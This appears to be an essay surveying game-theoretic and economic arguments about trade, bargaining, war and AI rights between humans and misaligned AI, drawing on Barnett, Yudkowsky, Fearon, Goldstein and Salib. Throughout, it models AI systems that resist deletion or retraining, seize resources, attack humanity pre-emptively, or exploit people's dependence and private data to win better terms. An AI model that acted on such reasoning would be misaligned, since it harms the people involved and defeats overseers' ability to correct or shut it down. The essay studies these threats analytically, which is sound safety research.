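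This refutes the claim that the strong never gain from dealing with the weak, but it does less to show that the weak will do well. Grace concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to people. In some of her bargains, the weaker side only gets out of the way. An ant that leaves the house to avoid being poisoned is better off than a poisoned ant, but worse off than one left alone in the kitchen. Compared with being left alone, the bargain is a transfer from the ant to the people in the house, and communication makes it possible.

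### Settling instead of fighting

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for language models, argues that even an AI able to defeat humanity would probably prefer a deal. Fighting uses up resources and might fail, so two sides that know each other's strength can usually find a division that both prefer to war. This is a standard starting point in the theory of war. *Freeing Thucydides* cites the political scientist James Fearon for it and adds that even a power almost certain to win would prefer some settlement. On this theory, rational parties fight only for special reasons, such as misjudging each other's strength, being unable to trust each other's promises, or wanting something they can't divide. Barnett sees no good reason to expect any of these problems between people and AI.

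Barnett imagines AIs that earn wages and buy what they want, while people live on their capital and on government benefits. The AIs would respect people's property partly out of habit and partly out of self-interest. Each generation of AI will eventually become obsolete too, so it has a reason not to start a custom of robbing the obsolete. Barnett puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5%, if transformative AI (technology at least as consequential as the Industrial Revolution) arrives this century. He considers it "highly likely" that people will at some point trade with AIs whose values differ from theirs. These are personal judgements, and the 5%, which is high for an optimist, does not come from a model of war.

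The terms of a settlement depend on what each side could get by fighting. *Agenda*, a research plan for enabling trades with partly misaligned AIs, describes a hypothetical AI with a 20% chance of taking over. The AI offers not to try, in return for a fifth of what is at stake and a promise that its developers won't delete it. If the developers then reveal defences that cut the AI's chance to 5%, its share falls accordingly. By the same arithmetic, an AI with a 99.9% chance could ask for 99.9%.

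People might still live comfortably on a tiny share of world income. In April 2024, commenting on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett objected to a definition of disempowerment that could cover people who receive under 1% of world income but live very well. He has a point, since 0.1% of an economy 10,000 times the size of today's would be ten times today's entire economy.

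But the AI would have to keep its side of the bargain as it grew stronger. An AI that accepts a fifth of what is at stake this year because it has a 20% chance of winning may have an 80% chance next year, and could then demand more. *Freeing Thucydides* makes a similar point about states. A promise not to exploit a rival who disarms isn't credible, because once the rival has disarmed, nothing forces the other side to keep the promise. Barnett has less reason to dismiss this commitment problem than the other two causes of war.

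### When taking pays better than trading

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and well-known writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the opposing case in 2024, in reply to people who think superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. To keep Earth lit, an AI that wanted to use all the Sun's light would have to give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of it. Yudkowsky pointed out that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it.

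Offering to trade doesn't solve the problem. Suppose someone hopes to get the $77 by selling Arnault a biscuit. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 of enjoyment from it, he can buy one elsewhere for much less. Likewise, an AI would give up Earth's sunlight in exchange for human work only if people could do more for it with that light than it could do itself. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

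His argument assumes that some AI will want nearly all the sunlight. He defends this by pointing out that companies keep training AI to pursue hard goals more persistently, since an AI that gives up easily is worth less to them. He also assumes that the AI doesn't care about people at all. Some of his critics reply that even a very faint concern might be enough for the AI to give up so little sunlight. That may be right, but then the AI's kindness, not trade, would be protecting people.

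Yudkowsky's deeper complaint is that comparative advantage assumes each party can refuse to trade and still produce for itself, as England and Portugal can with cloth and wine in Ricardo's example. Horses had no such choice. They understood commands and did valuable work for thousands of years, but being able to communicate didn't protect them. When engines could do that work for less than the cost of feed and stabling, people kept fewer horses. *On comparative advantage and AGI* cites a 40% fall in the world's horse population since 1890, and a 90% fall in Europe. Comparative advantage shows which worker should do which task to get the most output, but it doesn't guarantee that every worker earns enough to live on.

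Taking can also beat trading in the chips and poems example. Suppose the land, food and energy that keep the human alive for an hour would let the AI make 3 chips. Her two poems are worth at most 2 chips to it. Even if the AI gets both poems and gives her nothing but those resources, it ends up 1 chip an hour worse off than if it took the resources and wrote its own poems. The AI therefore does better by taking, unless doing so would lose it more than 1 chip an hour.

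If the AI also pays her for the poems, it has even more reason to take. At 0.75 chips a poem it pays 1.5 and gains only 0.5 from the trade, so taking is better unless it costs more than 2.5. In general, the AI does better by taking whenever

C < U − V + P,

where C is the cost of taking, U is what it could make from the resources that sustain her, V is the value of her work to it, and P is what it pays her, all in chips per hour. In this case U − V + P is 3 − 2 + 1.5, or 2.5.

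Comparative advantage still holds. By selling at 0.75 chips, the human earns 1.5 chips in an hour, compared with the 1 she could make alone. But the resources she lives on are worth 3 chips, so if she had to buy them, her earnings would cover only half.

U also tends to rise. If the AI learns to make 30 chips from those resources, her two poems are still worth at most 2. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes a similar point with a standard model of the economy:

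Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

Here Y is total output, A the level of technology, L labour, K capital such as machines and buildings, and W land, which nobody can make more of. The exponents measure how much each input matters. Barnett's model counts AIs that can do any human job as extra labour. A worker's wage equals what one more worker adds to output. If AI multiplies labour and capital by s while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by s^(−c). With an invented c of 0.1, a thousandfold increase halves wages.

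Better technology would push wages up, and Barnett thinks this effect could be the stronger one for many years. But he expects technological progress to slow eventually, and guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. His optimism about a settlement is consistent with this forecast, since he expects people could live on dividends, welfare and charity. But that optimism depends on people keeping their property and political rights, because their work may be worth very little.

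### What could make taking a bad deal

The simplest argument for trade is that force is expensive. The economist Garett Jones has pointed out that today's powerful people and countries mostly trade with the weak instead of destroying them. *AGI and war* accepts this but attributes it to the fact that most of the value in today's economy comes from human work, so a conqueror who kills people destroys most of what he could gain. In the example, this is like her poems being worth 6 chips an hour while her keep costs 3. Once her keep costs more than her work is worth, this reason for restraint disappears. Trade also doesn't rule out seizure, even while both sides profit from trading. European colonists bought furs from Native Americans for centuries and also took most of their land.

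An AI may also bear the losses from a seizure only once, while the gains continue. Suppose it loses a million chips in taking the resources. If it gains 1 chip an hour, it needs about 114 years to recover the loss. If it makes 30 chips an hour from the resources and gives up poems worth 2 chips an hour, it needs about four years. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues along these lines that an AI would be willing to rebel at worse odds the longer the future it looks forward to and the more efficiently it uses resources.

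Law can deter taking by punishing it. If courts catch half of all seizures and impose a penalty worth 4 chips an hour, the average penalty is 2 chips an hour. That is enough to deter an AI that already gets the poems for nothing and would gain only 1 by taking, but not one that pays her 0.75 a poem and would gain 2.5. Somebody must also be able to enforce the penalty against a very capable AI. Barnett argues that AIs would want to uphold the law themselves because they need it for their own dealings, and some legal scholars propose giving AIs the right to make contracts so that they have more to lose. But AIs could enforce property rights among themselves and leave people out. Slave-owning societies often had elaborate contract and property laws that did not protect slaves.

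A law against theft also doesn't stop an AI from outbidding people. If the human rents her land, her landlord can let it to the AI for up to 3 chips an hour, while she can pay 2 at most. She loses her home although nobody has broken the law. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes Noah Smith, who accepts that AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until people can't afford food. He expects governments to prevent this by taxing the owners or limiting how much energy AI can use. That may well happen, but as the essay points out, his answer replaces an economic argument with a political one.

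Suppose instead that she owns twice the resources she needs. She can live on half and rent the other half to the AI for up to 3 chips an hour, without writing any poems. If the AI learns to make 30 chips from them, her rent can rise toward 30. Progress that would drive her out if she were a tenant would therefore make her rich, provided that the AI can't take what she owns.

Others reply that people, unlike horses, will have something to sell. *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok 2025) argues that engines replaced horses so completely because they were better by a similar margin at everything horses did, whereas AI's lead over people varies from task to task. Economists find that even more and less educated workers can't fully replace one another. People can also use new technology to produce more, whereas a horse can't use a tractor. In the example, if better tools let her write four poems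 an hour, her work is worth up to 4 chips and can cover her keep. But this lasts only while her output rises at least as fast as what the AI can make from the same resources. Tabarrok acknowledges that the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises.

Some goods may be valuable because a person made them. If a buyer would pay 2 chips for a human poem, a person who writes two an hour produces 4 chips' worth of poems an hour, and she can cover her living costs at any price above 1.5 chips a poem. But an AI with no interest in people has no obvious reason to want such a poem. Tabarrok expects the buyers to be people who own the AI and spend the income from it on handmade goods, restaurant service and health care. *On comparative advantage and AGI* agrees that people may go on preferring human athletes, entertainers and companions, but notes that people also still keep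 horses for pleasure, in far smaller numbers than when they needed them for work. Customers for human-made goods also need money, which has to come from property or the state if wages are low.

The case for trade therefore depends on people having secure ownership of land, energy and capital, and on the AI losing more than U − V + P if it takes them. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* accepts that comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade where such protections already exist, but argues that trade adds no security of its own. In the example, trade adds a little security, because her poems lower the AI's gain from taking her resources by up to 2 chips an hour. That is most of the gain when the AI can make 3 chips from her resources, and about a fifteenth when it can make 30.

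## The case that the interaction is mostly about dividing resources

In the chips and poems example, the human gained half a chip an hour from selling poems at 0.75 chips each, but up to 3 chips an hour from renting spare resources to the AI. On the distributive view, this difference is typical. People and AI can gain from dealing with each other, but what matters most to people is how much land, energy, computing power, income and influence they hold, and that depends on their bargaining power.

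Some of these things can't grow for everyone at once. Land is nearly fixed, and a group's share of the votes doesn't rise when everyone gets richer. The supply of energy and computing power does grow, but a data centre and a town can't use the same megawatt. On the distributive view, how people fare will depend more on the struggle over shares than on the size of the surplus.

### Where bargaining power comes from

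Suppose an AI would get 5 on its own and a human would get 2, while together they can get 10. The surplus is 3, and both gain from any division that gives the AI more than 5 and the human more than 2. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among such divisions. If a is the AI's share and h the human's, they pick the shares that maximise the product of their gains:

(a − 5) × (h − 2), with a + h = 10

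| AI's share | Human's share | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.25 |
| 6.5 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 |

The best division is 6.5 and 3.5, which splits the surplus equally. Nash proved that no other rule meets four conditions: the players waste nothing, players in identical positions get identical shares, the units used to measure each player's payoff don't affect the result, and neither does removing a division the players wouldn't have chosen. Because of the condition about units, the rule doesn't require comparing a person's welfare with whatever an AI pursues.

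If an AI can earn 5 alone, a human can earn 2 alone, and together they earn 10, an equal split of the surplus gives the AI 6.5 and the human 3.5. The AI gets more because its outside option is better. If it learns to earn 7 alone while the joint total stays at 10, the surplus shrinks from 3 to 1 and the payoffs become 7.5 and 2.5. The human loses 1 although her work is as useful as before. Cutting her outside option from 2 to 0, with the AI's still at 5, would lead to the same payoffs. An AI that bargains hard therefore has a reason to make people more dependent on it, even when doing so produces nothing.

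The split also depends on how the two sides bargain. If the AI can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can offer the human slightly more than 2 and keep almost 8. With the outside options as the baseline, this is capture. With the equal split as the baseline, it is a transfer of about 1.5. The AI needs the last word to do this, which means that she can't reply with an offer of her own or go to a rival. (People in bargaining experiments often reject such offers, even at a cost to themselves.)

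When both sides can keep making offers, patience matters. The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed this case in 1982. Suppose the sides take turns, and each round of delay makes the surplus worth 10% less to the human, who has rent to pay, and 1% less to the AI. Write x for the fraction of the surplus the AI keeps when it makes the offer, and y for the fraction the human keeps when she makes it. Each offers the other just enough to make waiting for the next round pointless, so

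1 − x = 0.9y and 1 − y = 0.99x.

This gives x ≈ 0.92 and y ≈ 0.09. The AI gets between 7.7 and 7.8 of the 10, whoever starts. But an AI isn't always the patient side. If it expects its developer to replace it within months, it has little time to enjoy a better deal, so it may settle quickly.

Better information helps in a different way. Suppose the human's outside option is equally likely to be 2 or 3, and only she knows which. If the AI makes a final offer of 2, she accepts half the time, and the AI averages 6.5. If it offers 3, she always accepts and the AI gets 7, so it offers 3. A human whose outside option is 2 gains 1 because the AI doesn't know it. An AI that had learned this from her messages and bank statements could offer her 2 and keep the difference.

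Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, cite the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that when each side knows the other's limit, whoever makes the first firm offer wins. But if both sides mail binding demands before reading the other's, there is no sale. In the example they fall back to 5 and 2, as when both drivers in a game of chicken refuse to yield. A fast agent has an advantage in committing first, but it can't be sure the other side won't also commit before reading its demand.

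### When the outside option is war

Barnett's argument that an AI would rather settle than fight uses a model that is largely about dividing resources. The model, from Fearon's (1995) *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats war as a lottery over a prize worth 1, in which the winner takes everything and both sides bear a cost. Suppose an AI would beat humanity with probability 0.7 and war would cost each side 0.1. The AI expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, and humanity expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8. In general, both sides prefer peace when the AI's share is between p − c_A and p + c_H, where p is its chance of winning, c_A is its cost of war and c_H is humanity's.

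The shared interest is the 0.2 they save by not fighting. The other 0.8 goes to whoever could have expected it from a war.

| AI's chance of winning | AI shares that both sides prefer to war | Humanity's share if they split the saving equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.1 |

Peace saves 0.2 in every row, but humanity's share falls from 0.7 to 0.1 as the AI's chance of winning rises. The last column applies Nash's bargaining rule, with war as the outside option. A side that loses less from fighting also gets better terms. If the AI has a 0.7 chance of winning and war reduces its payoff by only 0.01, it won't take less than 0.69, and an equal split of what peace saves leaves humanity with 0.255 instead of 0.3.

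These settlements look good because they are compared with war, but an entirely peaceful relationship can still include a very large transfer. Suppose people control 95% of the disputed resources today, and the AI becomes strong enough to win a war 70% of the time. If people settle for 30%, they are better off than they would be after an average war by the equivalent of 10% of the resources. Compared with today, they have handed over 65% of them.

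### Why the bargain could fail

Barnett dismisses three causes of war: misjudged strength, promises that can't be trusted, and prizes that can't be divided. Fearon himself gives little weight to the last, since the parties can usually add payments, link several issues or draw lots. He takes the other two more seriously.

Suppose the AI thinks it would win a war with probability 0.9, while humanity thinks its own chance is 0.6. If each side's losses from fighting would equal 0.1 of the value of the disputed resources, the AI won't accept a share below 0.8 and humanity won't accept one below 0.5, so no deal is possible. In general, bargaining breaks down when the two estimates add up to more than 1 plus the combined losses from war. When those losses are smaller, less disagreement is enough to prevent a deal.

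Honest talk could close the gap, but a weak side gains by looking strong, and a strong side may weaken itself by explaining how it would win. An AI that had found a security hole in a power grid couldn't easily prove it without prompting someone to fix it. In Baliga and Sjöström's analysis, if both sides know their relative strength and hide only how much war would hurt them, a mediator can keep the peace by proposing shares in proportion to strength. If they hide their strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side can then get a larger share only by accepting some risk of war, since a weak side would otherwise claim the same share.

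In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI & Society*, published online July 2025), Simon Goldstein argues that both kinds of failure are especially likely between people and AI. Nobody can convert scores on AI tests into odds of winning a conflict. There is no record of earlier wars between people and AI, weapons that work on one side may do nothing to the other, and AI systems can act unpredictably in new situations.

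Uncertainty alone doesn't rule out a deal, because both sides could be unsure and still agree on the odds. Goldstein replies that AIs and people may analyse the same evidence differently. Many people may also keep thinking of AIs as docile servants and put their own chance of winning close to 1. In Fearon's strict model, rational parties with the same information reach the same estimate, so the model leaves out these failures of judgement. But Fearon suspected that such failures matter more than secrets about military strength. He knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their chance of winning because an opponent stood firm.

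A research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation suggests that if two parties both trusted a war simulator, they could divide the prize according to simulated battles instead of fighting real ones. Goldstein recommends more modest steps, such as wargames and better measures of AI capabilities. If these show that the AI is stronger than people thought, humanity avoids a war but has to accept a smaller share.

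### Bargaining with a side that keeps getting stronger

Accurate information doesn't help if the balance is about to change. Fearon extends his model to many periods, in which the rising side makes a demand each time and the other side accepts it or fights. Suppose the prize is worth 1 every year, and each year counts 0.9 as much as the year before, so the whole future is worth 10. A war costs each side 1, and the winner keeps the prize for good. The AI would win with probability 0.3 this year and 0.7 from next year on. (The numbers are invented.)

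If humanity fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it waits, the AI will demand 0.8 of each year's prize from next year on, which is the most humanity would then give up to avoid a war. Even if the AI lets humanity have this year's entire prize, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. So humanity fights, although both sides would do better with a permanent split that gave the AI 0.3 of the prize each year. That split is worth 7 to humanity and 3 to the AI, compared with 6 and 2 from war. The split fails because the AI can't commit to asking for so little once it is stronger.

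Write δ for the weight of next year relative to this year, p₁ and p₂ for the AI's chances now and later, and c for humanity's cost of war. Humanity attacks early whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

In the example, a rise from 30% to 35% is already enough, because the AI can offer at most a single year's prize as compensation. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, so humanity doesn't need to expect an attack. His example is German leaders in 1914, who worried about what a stronger Russia could demand. He doubts that this fear alone caused the war, but thinks it made them more willing to risk one.

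Goldstein expects AI's power to rise for three reasons: developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems increasingly help improve AI. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, since bargaining can often keep up with gradual change. One of his remedies is to cap the growth of AI capabilities. In the example, if the AI gave up the whole prize in the first year, capping its later chance of winning at 34% would be just enough to keep the peace.

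Some deals change the bargaining power of the parties who make them. In Hadfield-Menell's off-switch model, an AI that shares a person's goals has no reason to resist the switch. But an AI with other goals would lose some of its power by accepting one, and would then get worse terms in every later negotiation. A deal that let the AI improve itself would instead leave people weaker in the next negotiation. Fearon describes a similar problem in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland. Finland refused partly because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more, and the refusal led to war.

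A compromise on self-improvement may be possible, though Goldstein sees no obvious one. Baliga and Sjöström describe a trap named after King Ethelred, who paid Danish invaders to leave and so funded stronger invaders. They add that a series of short-term deals may avoid the trap if power grows smoothly with wealth and both sides can keep promises for a short time. People could release computing power to an AI in small amounts and stop if it broke an agreement. It is harder to see how they could divide control of an off switch this way, or how the method would work if the AI's abilities jumped suddenly.

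If war broke out, both sides might still want to limit it. Goldstein describes this as a stag hunt in which limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and total war only 0.1. Human enemies often coordinate on obvious limits, such as a coast or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, and each side respects these limits partly because the other can retaliate in kind. AIs may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return, and their data centres may be inside human cities. To restore some symmetry, he suggests, among other things, giving AIs their own territory, possibly Antarctica.

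Treating "AI" and "humanity" as two players is a large simplification, since different AIs may serve rival companies and governments. Goldstein replies that AIs could fight without a government of their own, as groups do in civil wars. He also limits his argument to AIs of roughly human-level power, because much stronger ones would have little or no need to bargain with humans.

### Whether the weaker side can gain ground

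So far the chance of winning has been a given number, but each side can choose how much effort to put into power. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argues that poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have more reason to fight. Heley (2022), in notes also titled *The Paradox of Power*, sets out the model. Each side divides its resources between production, E, and fighting, F. In the simplest version, total income is E_A + E_H, and the AI's share of it is

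F_A^m / (F_A^m + F_H^m).

The exponent m measures how decisive conflict is, meaning how strongly an advantage in fighting effort affects the shares. The following outcomes are equilibria, rounded to whole numbers, for invented amounts of resources:

| Resources: AI, human | m | Fighting effort: AI, human | Total income | Income: AI, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 30 | 1 | 25, 25 | 50 | 25, 25 |
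| 70, 30 | 4 | 38, 30 | 32 | 23, 9 |
| 96, 4 | 1 | 16, 4 | 80 | 64, 16 |
| 96, 4 | 4 | 10, 4 | 86 | 84, 2 |

In the first row the human has 30% of the resources and gets half the income. Producing more would mostly enlarge a pool that the AI also takes from, while fighting wins her part of what the AI makes. She gains relative to the AI but gets 25 instead of the 30 she would have had if both had only produced and kept their own output. In the third row she gains both relative to the AI and compared with that baseline, getting 16 instead of 4. The paradox disappears when conflict is decisive. With m at 4 and resources of 96 for the AI and 4 for the human, her share falls to just under 3%.

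The model also assumes that both sides are equally skilled at fighting, which is wrong for a contest with a more capable AI. Numbers and determination can make up for having fewer resources more easily than for being much less skilled. Suppose each unit of the AI's effort counts for ten of hers. With resources of 70 and 30 and m at 1, she puts everything she has into fighting and gets about 20% of the income, while the AI uses only about 12 of its 70 on fighting.

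People may get a larger share where the AI's advantage lies mainly in production. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, note that a party's share can fall as its productivity rises, because a more productive party gives up more output when it fights and so may fight less. But an AI that is also better at persuasion, hacking and lobbying has less of this weakness.

The weaker side will not always resist, either. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) analyzes a related model in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of their ratio. In that model, the outcome can be peace, submission, insurgency or war.

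Hirshleifer applies the paradox to politics as well as war, and uses it to explain why governments redistribute income from rich to poor. This political use is probably the most helpful one for people facing capable AI, because a vote counts the same whatever the voter produces. People whose work is worth little could still vote for a larger share. They would need to keep control of the institutions that count votes and collect taxes, and an AI bargaining over shares would have reason to seek influence over those institutions too.

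### Whether growth makes shares unimportant

A different reply is that if AI makes the economy grow fast enough, people needn't care much about their share, because, as Barnett points out, they can live well on a tiny fraction of world income. This is a strong answer to the distributive view for food, medicine and most manufactured goods.

It works less well for things that growth doesn't multiply. If the price of land rises in step with the economy, 1% of world income will buy about as much land as it does today. Similarly, people who want influence over the future don't gain more of it just because the future is richer.

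Growth can also make a fight over shares more likely. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that longer time horizons can lead to conflict instead of settlement, and this can happen in Fearon's model. Suppose the AI's chances of winning a war are still 30% this year and 70% later, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of everything still at stake by fighting. If each year counts half as much as the one before, humanity is indifferent between fighting now and taking this year's whole prize in return for peace. If the prize also grows by 50% a year, next year counts for 0.75 of this year instead of 0.5. Humanity then does better by fighting now, because most of the value lies in years when the AI will be stronger.

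## The case that the interaction is a contest over control

Some researchers think control, meaning who can switch off, retrain or overrule whom, is a more important dispute between people and AI than how to divide land, energy and income, which can be shared in any proportion. A company could promise an AI 30% of a data centre, but the promise is worth little if the company can delete the AI next week. If the AI can prevent the deletion, the company can't be sure of keeping the other 70%. On this view, each side threatens the other until one gives way or they end up in open conflict. The view concerns AIs with goals of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI that shared a person's goals would have no reason to resist her off switch.

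People and AI could divide control to some extent. For example, an engineer might keep the right to switch an AI off but need a court's approval to change its goals. But whoever has final authority can use it to take back everything else, so one concession may settle every later dispute. Bargaining with a side that keeps getting stronger raises the same problem of trust, except that here a single act can shift all the power.

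### Attack or ignore

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, the philosopher who wrote *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, have developed this view in the *Virginia Law Review*. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that under today's law, people and capable AIs would each do best by attacking the other, and that giving AIs certain legal rights could change this. They have in mind AIs whose goals conflict with people's and which can anticipate how people will react. They sort such AIs by power:

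| Power | What would happen in a conflict | What legal rights could do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | People can reliably control the AI, however much its goals differ from theirs | Very little, because the AI is no large-scale threat |
| Moderate | The AI is roughly at human level, give or take a lot, and could win or lose | Possibly prevent a war |
| High | The AI can reliably overpower humanity | Nothing: "We are dead either way" |

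Their example of low power is GPT-4, a 2023 model that its owner could turn off instantly, but their argument is mainly about moderate power.

Under today's law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. The company may alter or delete it, and police and courts will take the company's side. If an AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company gains by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI can't pursue its own goals on the side, because the company owns all its time and earnings. An AI that understands this expects to be replaced and so has a reason to resist. The company gets most of the benefit of a shutdown, but the AI might retaliate against anyone it expects to help the company, so other people bear much of the risk.

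Salib and Goldstein reduce the conflict to one choice. Each side can attack or ignore the other. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, it means doing whatever would stop people from pursuing their goals. Both have a reason to make an attack permanent, since an enemy that recovers can strike back. Each cell shows the AI's payoff, then humanity's:

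| Default game | Humanity attacks | Humanity ignores |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If its opponent ignores it, a player gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring the opponent. If its opponent attacks, the player gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring the opponent. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

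The numbers are invented, and Salib and Goldstein say that only their order matters. They get that order by assuming that a successful attacker gains resources the other side would have used, and that attacking is easier than defending. They also assume that attacks destroy resources, and destroy more when both sides attack. Threats of punishment don't change the result, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

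### Protecting AIs or trading with them

Suppose the law forbade people to delete an AI or change its goals without good reason. A company could still make it work almost entirely for the company's benefit. Salib and Goldstein call this exploitation, and the AI can respond by obeying or attacking:

| Protected AI | Humanity exploits | Humanity ignores |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
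| AI obeys | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In the only equilibrium, people exploit and the AI obeys. Compared with mutual attack, this outcome creates a surplus of 3,000, of which people capture 2,500. Compared with mutual ignoring, it is a transfer in which the AI loses 1,500 and people gain only 500.

The arrangement is fragile. An obedient AI must get more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and people must get more than 3,000, or they would rather ignore the AI, which could then gain 5,000 by attacking them. Since the two sides have 5,000 to divide, the AI's share must be between 1,000 and 2,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only that much to divide, and no such law could prevent fighting. People could also repeal the law later, and the more generous it was to AIs, the more they would gain by repealing it.

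Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI invents a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Without enforcement, this is a small prisoner's dilemma, since the buyer gains by withholding the computing time and the AI gains by withholding the vaccine. If each can sue the other, both do better by keeping the bargain, and each gets a payoff of 3 in the model. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue for damage makes it harder for people to get good terms by threatening to destroy the AI.

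Each side gets only 3 from a trade, compared with 5,000 from an attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than 5,000, and Salib and Goldstein conclude that by then peace yields more than attack.

Human conflicts provide reasonable evidence that trade can reduce violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These cases are weaker evidence about AI, since neither side could copy itself or expect to stop needing human workers.

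### How much trade is enough

The model doesn't count later gains for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that doing so would in general only raise the number of trades required, but this holds only when the discount is very small. Suppose each trade counts δ times as much as the one before. An endless series of trades worth 3 each is then worth 3/(1 − δ), and this beats an attack when

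3/(1 − δ) > 5,000, or δ > 0.9994.

If δ is any smaller, no number of trades is enough. If the two sides trade every day, they can discount the future by about 20% a year and still prefer peace. If they trade once a week, the limit is about 3%. Any chance that trading will stop also lowers δ. For instance, the AI may stop needing people, or a new government may cancel its rights. Larger or more frequent trades make the condition easier to meet, and Salib and Goldstein expect many billions of contracts.

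The 1,667 trades also have to be future trades. In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 however much it earned before, so an AI that had already earned 6,000 would lose by attacking. More plausibly, it would keep the 6,000 and gain another 5,000. Past trade then gives it no reason to hold back, and it attacks once it expects too few further trades. If people can see that moment coming, they have a reason to attack first, and the AI has a reason to attack before they do. Salib and Goldstein accept that peace depends on the game having no known end.

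Even with enough trade to come, the result is a stag hunt, in which mutual peace and mutual attack are both equilibria. Write V for what peaceful trade is worth to each side, and q for the probability that the other side will choose it. Trading is worth qV on average, while attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). Trading is therefore better when

q > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

| Value of trade to each side | How likely the other side must be to trade |
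|---|---|
| 5,100 | 91% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | 20% |
| 14,000 | 10% |

When trade is worth only slightly more than an attack, a little suspicion is enough to start a war. Salib and Goldstein think trade will be worth far more, but they also want people to grant AIs rights early, before AIs become dangerous. People lose something when they give up some control over a weak AI, so doing it is better evidence of peaceful intentions than a promise.

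### Limits and objections

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights will not protect people who have nothing to sell. As with other arguments from comparative advantage, much depends on what the AI lacks. If it lacks energy, it does better by taking energy from people and letting them starve. If it lacks advanced chips, which people don't need to live, it can pay people to do work that would otherwise use those chips. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might end its energy shortage by building fusion reactors, but people would have to survive until then.

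Rights could also help a moderate-power AI earn enough to become a high-power one. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence. They would also deny AIs broad rights to privacy and to copy themselves. An AI that broke these rules would face a penalty based on how much the violation helped it gain uncontrollable power, even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

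They conclude that where rights make any difference, they are more likely to reduce the danger than increase it. War is practically certain without rights, they argue, so the worst that rights can do is postpone it until the AI is stronger. That near-certainty depends on the default game being a prisoner's dilemma. If it is a stag hunt or chicken, the two sides might avoid war without rights, and rights that made the AI stronger could then do more harm than good.

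In an online discussion of the article, a critic asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. One of its authors answered, much as Barnett does, that a tiny share of a vast economy could be enough, and compared people to South Korea, which grew rich partly by trading with larger economies. The critic replied that a country's workforce grows slowly, whereas anyone with hardware can make more AI workers on demand, so people might soon lose even their comparative advantage. The critic also expected AIs to respect human property only until they could safely take it, so that a truce would give them time to prepare. One suggested remedy was to grant rights to the first AIs but not to unlimited copies, and to cap their wealth.

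Another participant hoped that AIs would restrain one another, since any AI that helped destroy humanity would then have to live with other AIs that had just shown they were willing to do the same. The critic answered that checks and balances work among people because each person needs others to become powerful, while an AI that can copy itself does not. The worry about a temporary truce seems the most serious, because the payoff from attacking is fixed in the model of repeated trade. If that payoff grows faster than the value of future trade, peace eventually stops being worthwhile.

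### Prisoner's dilemma or chicken

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the default game could instead be chicken or a stag hunt. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many kinds of conflict and because it is the hardest of these games to escape. Those are good reasons to prepare for a prisoner's dilemma, but they don't show that people and AI will be in one.

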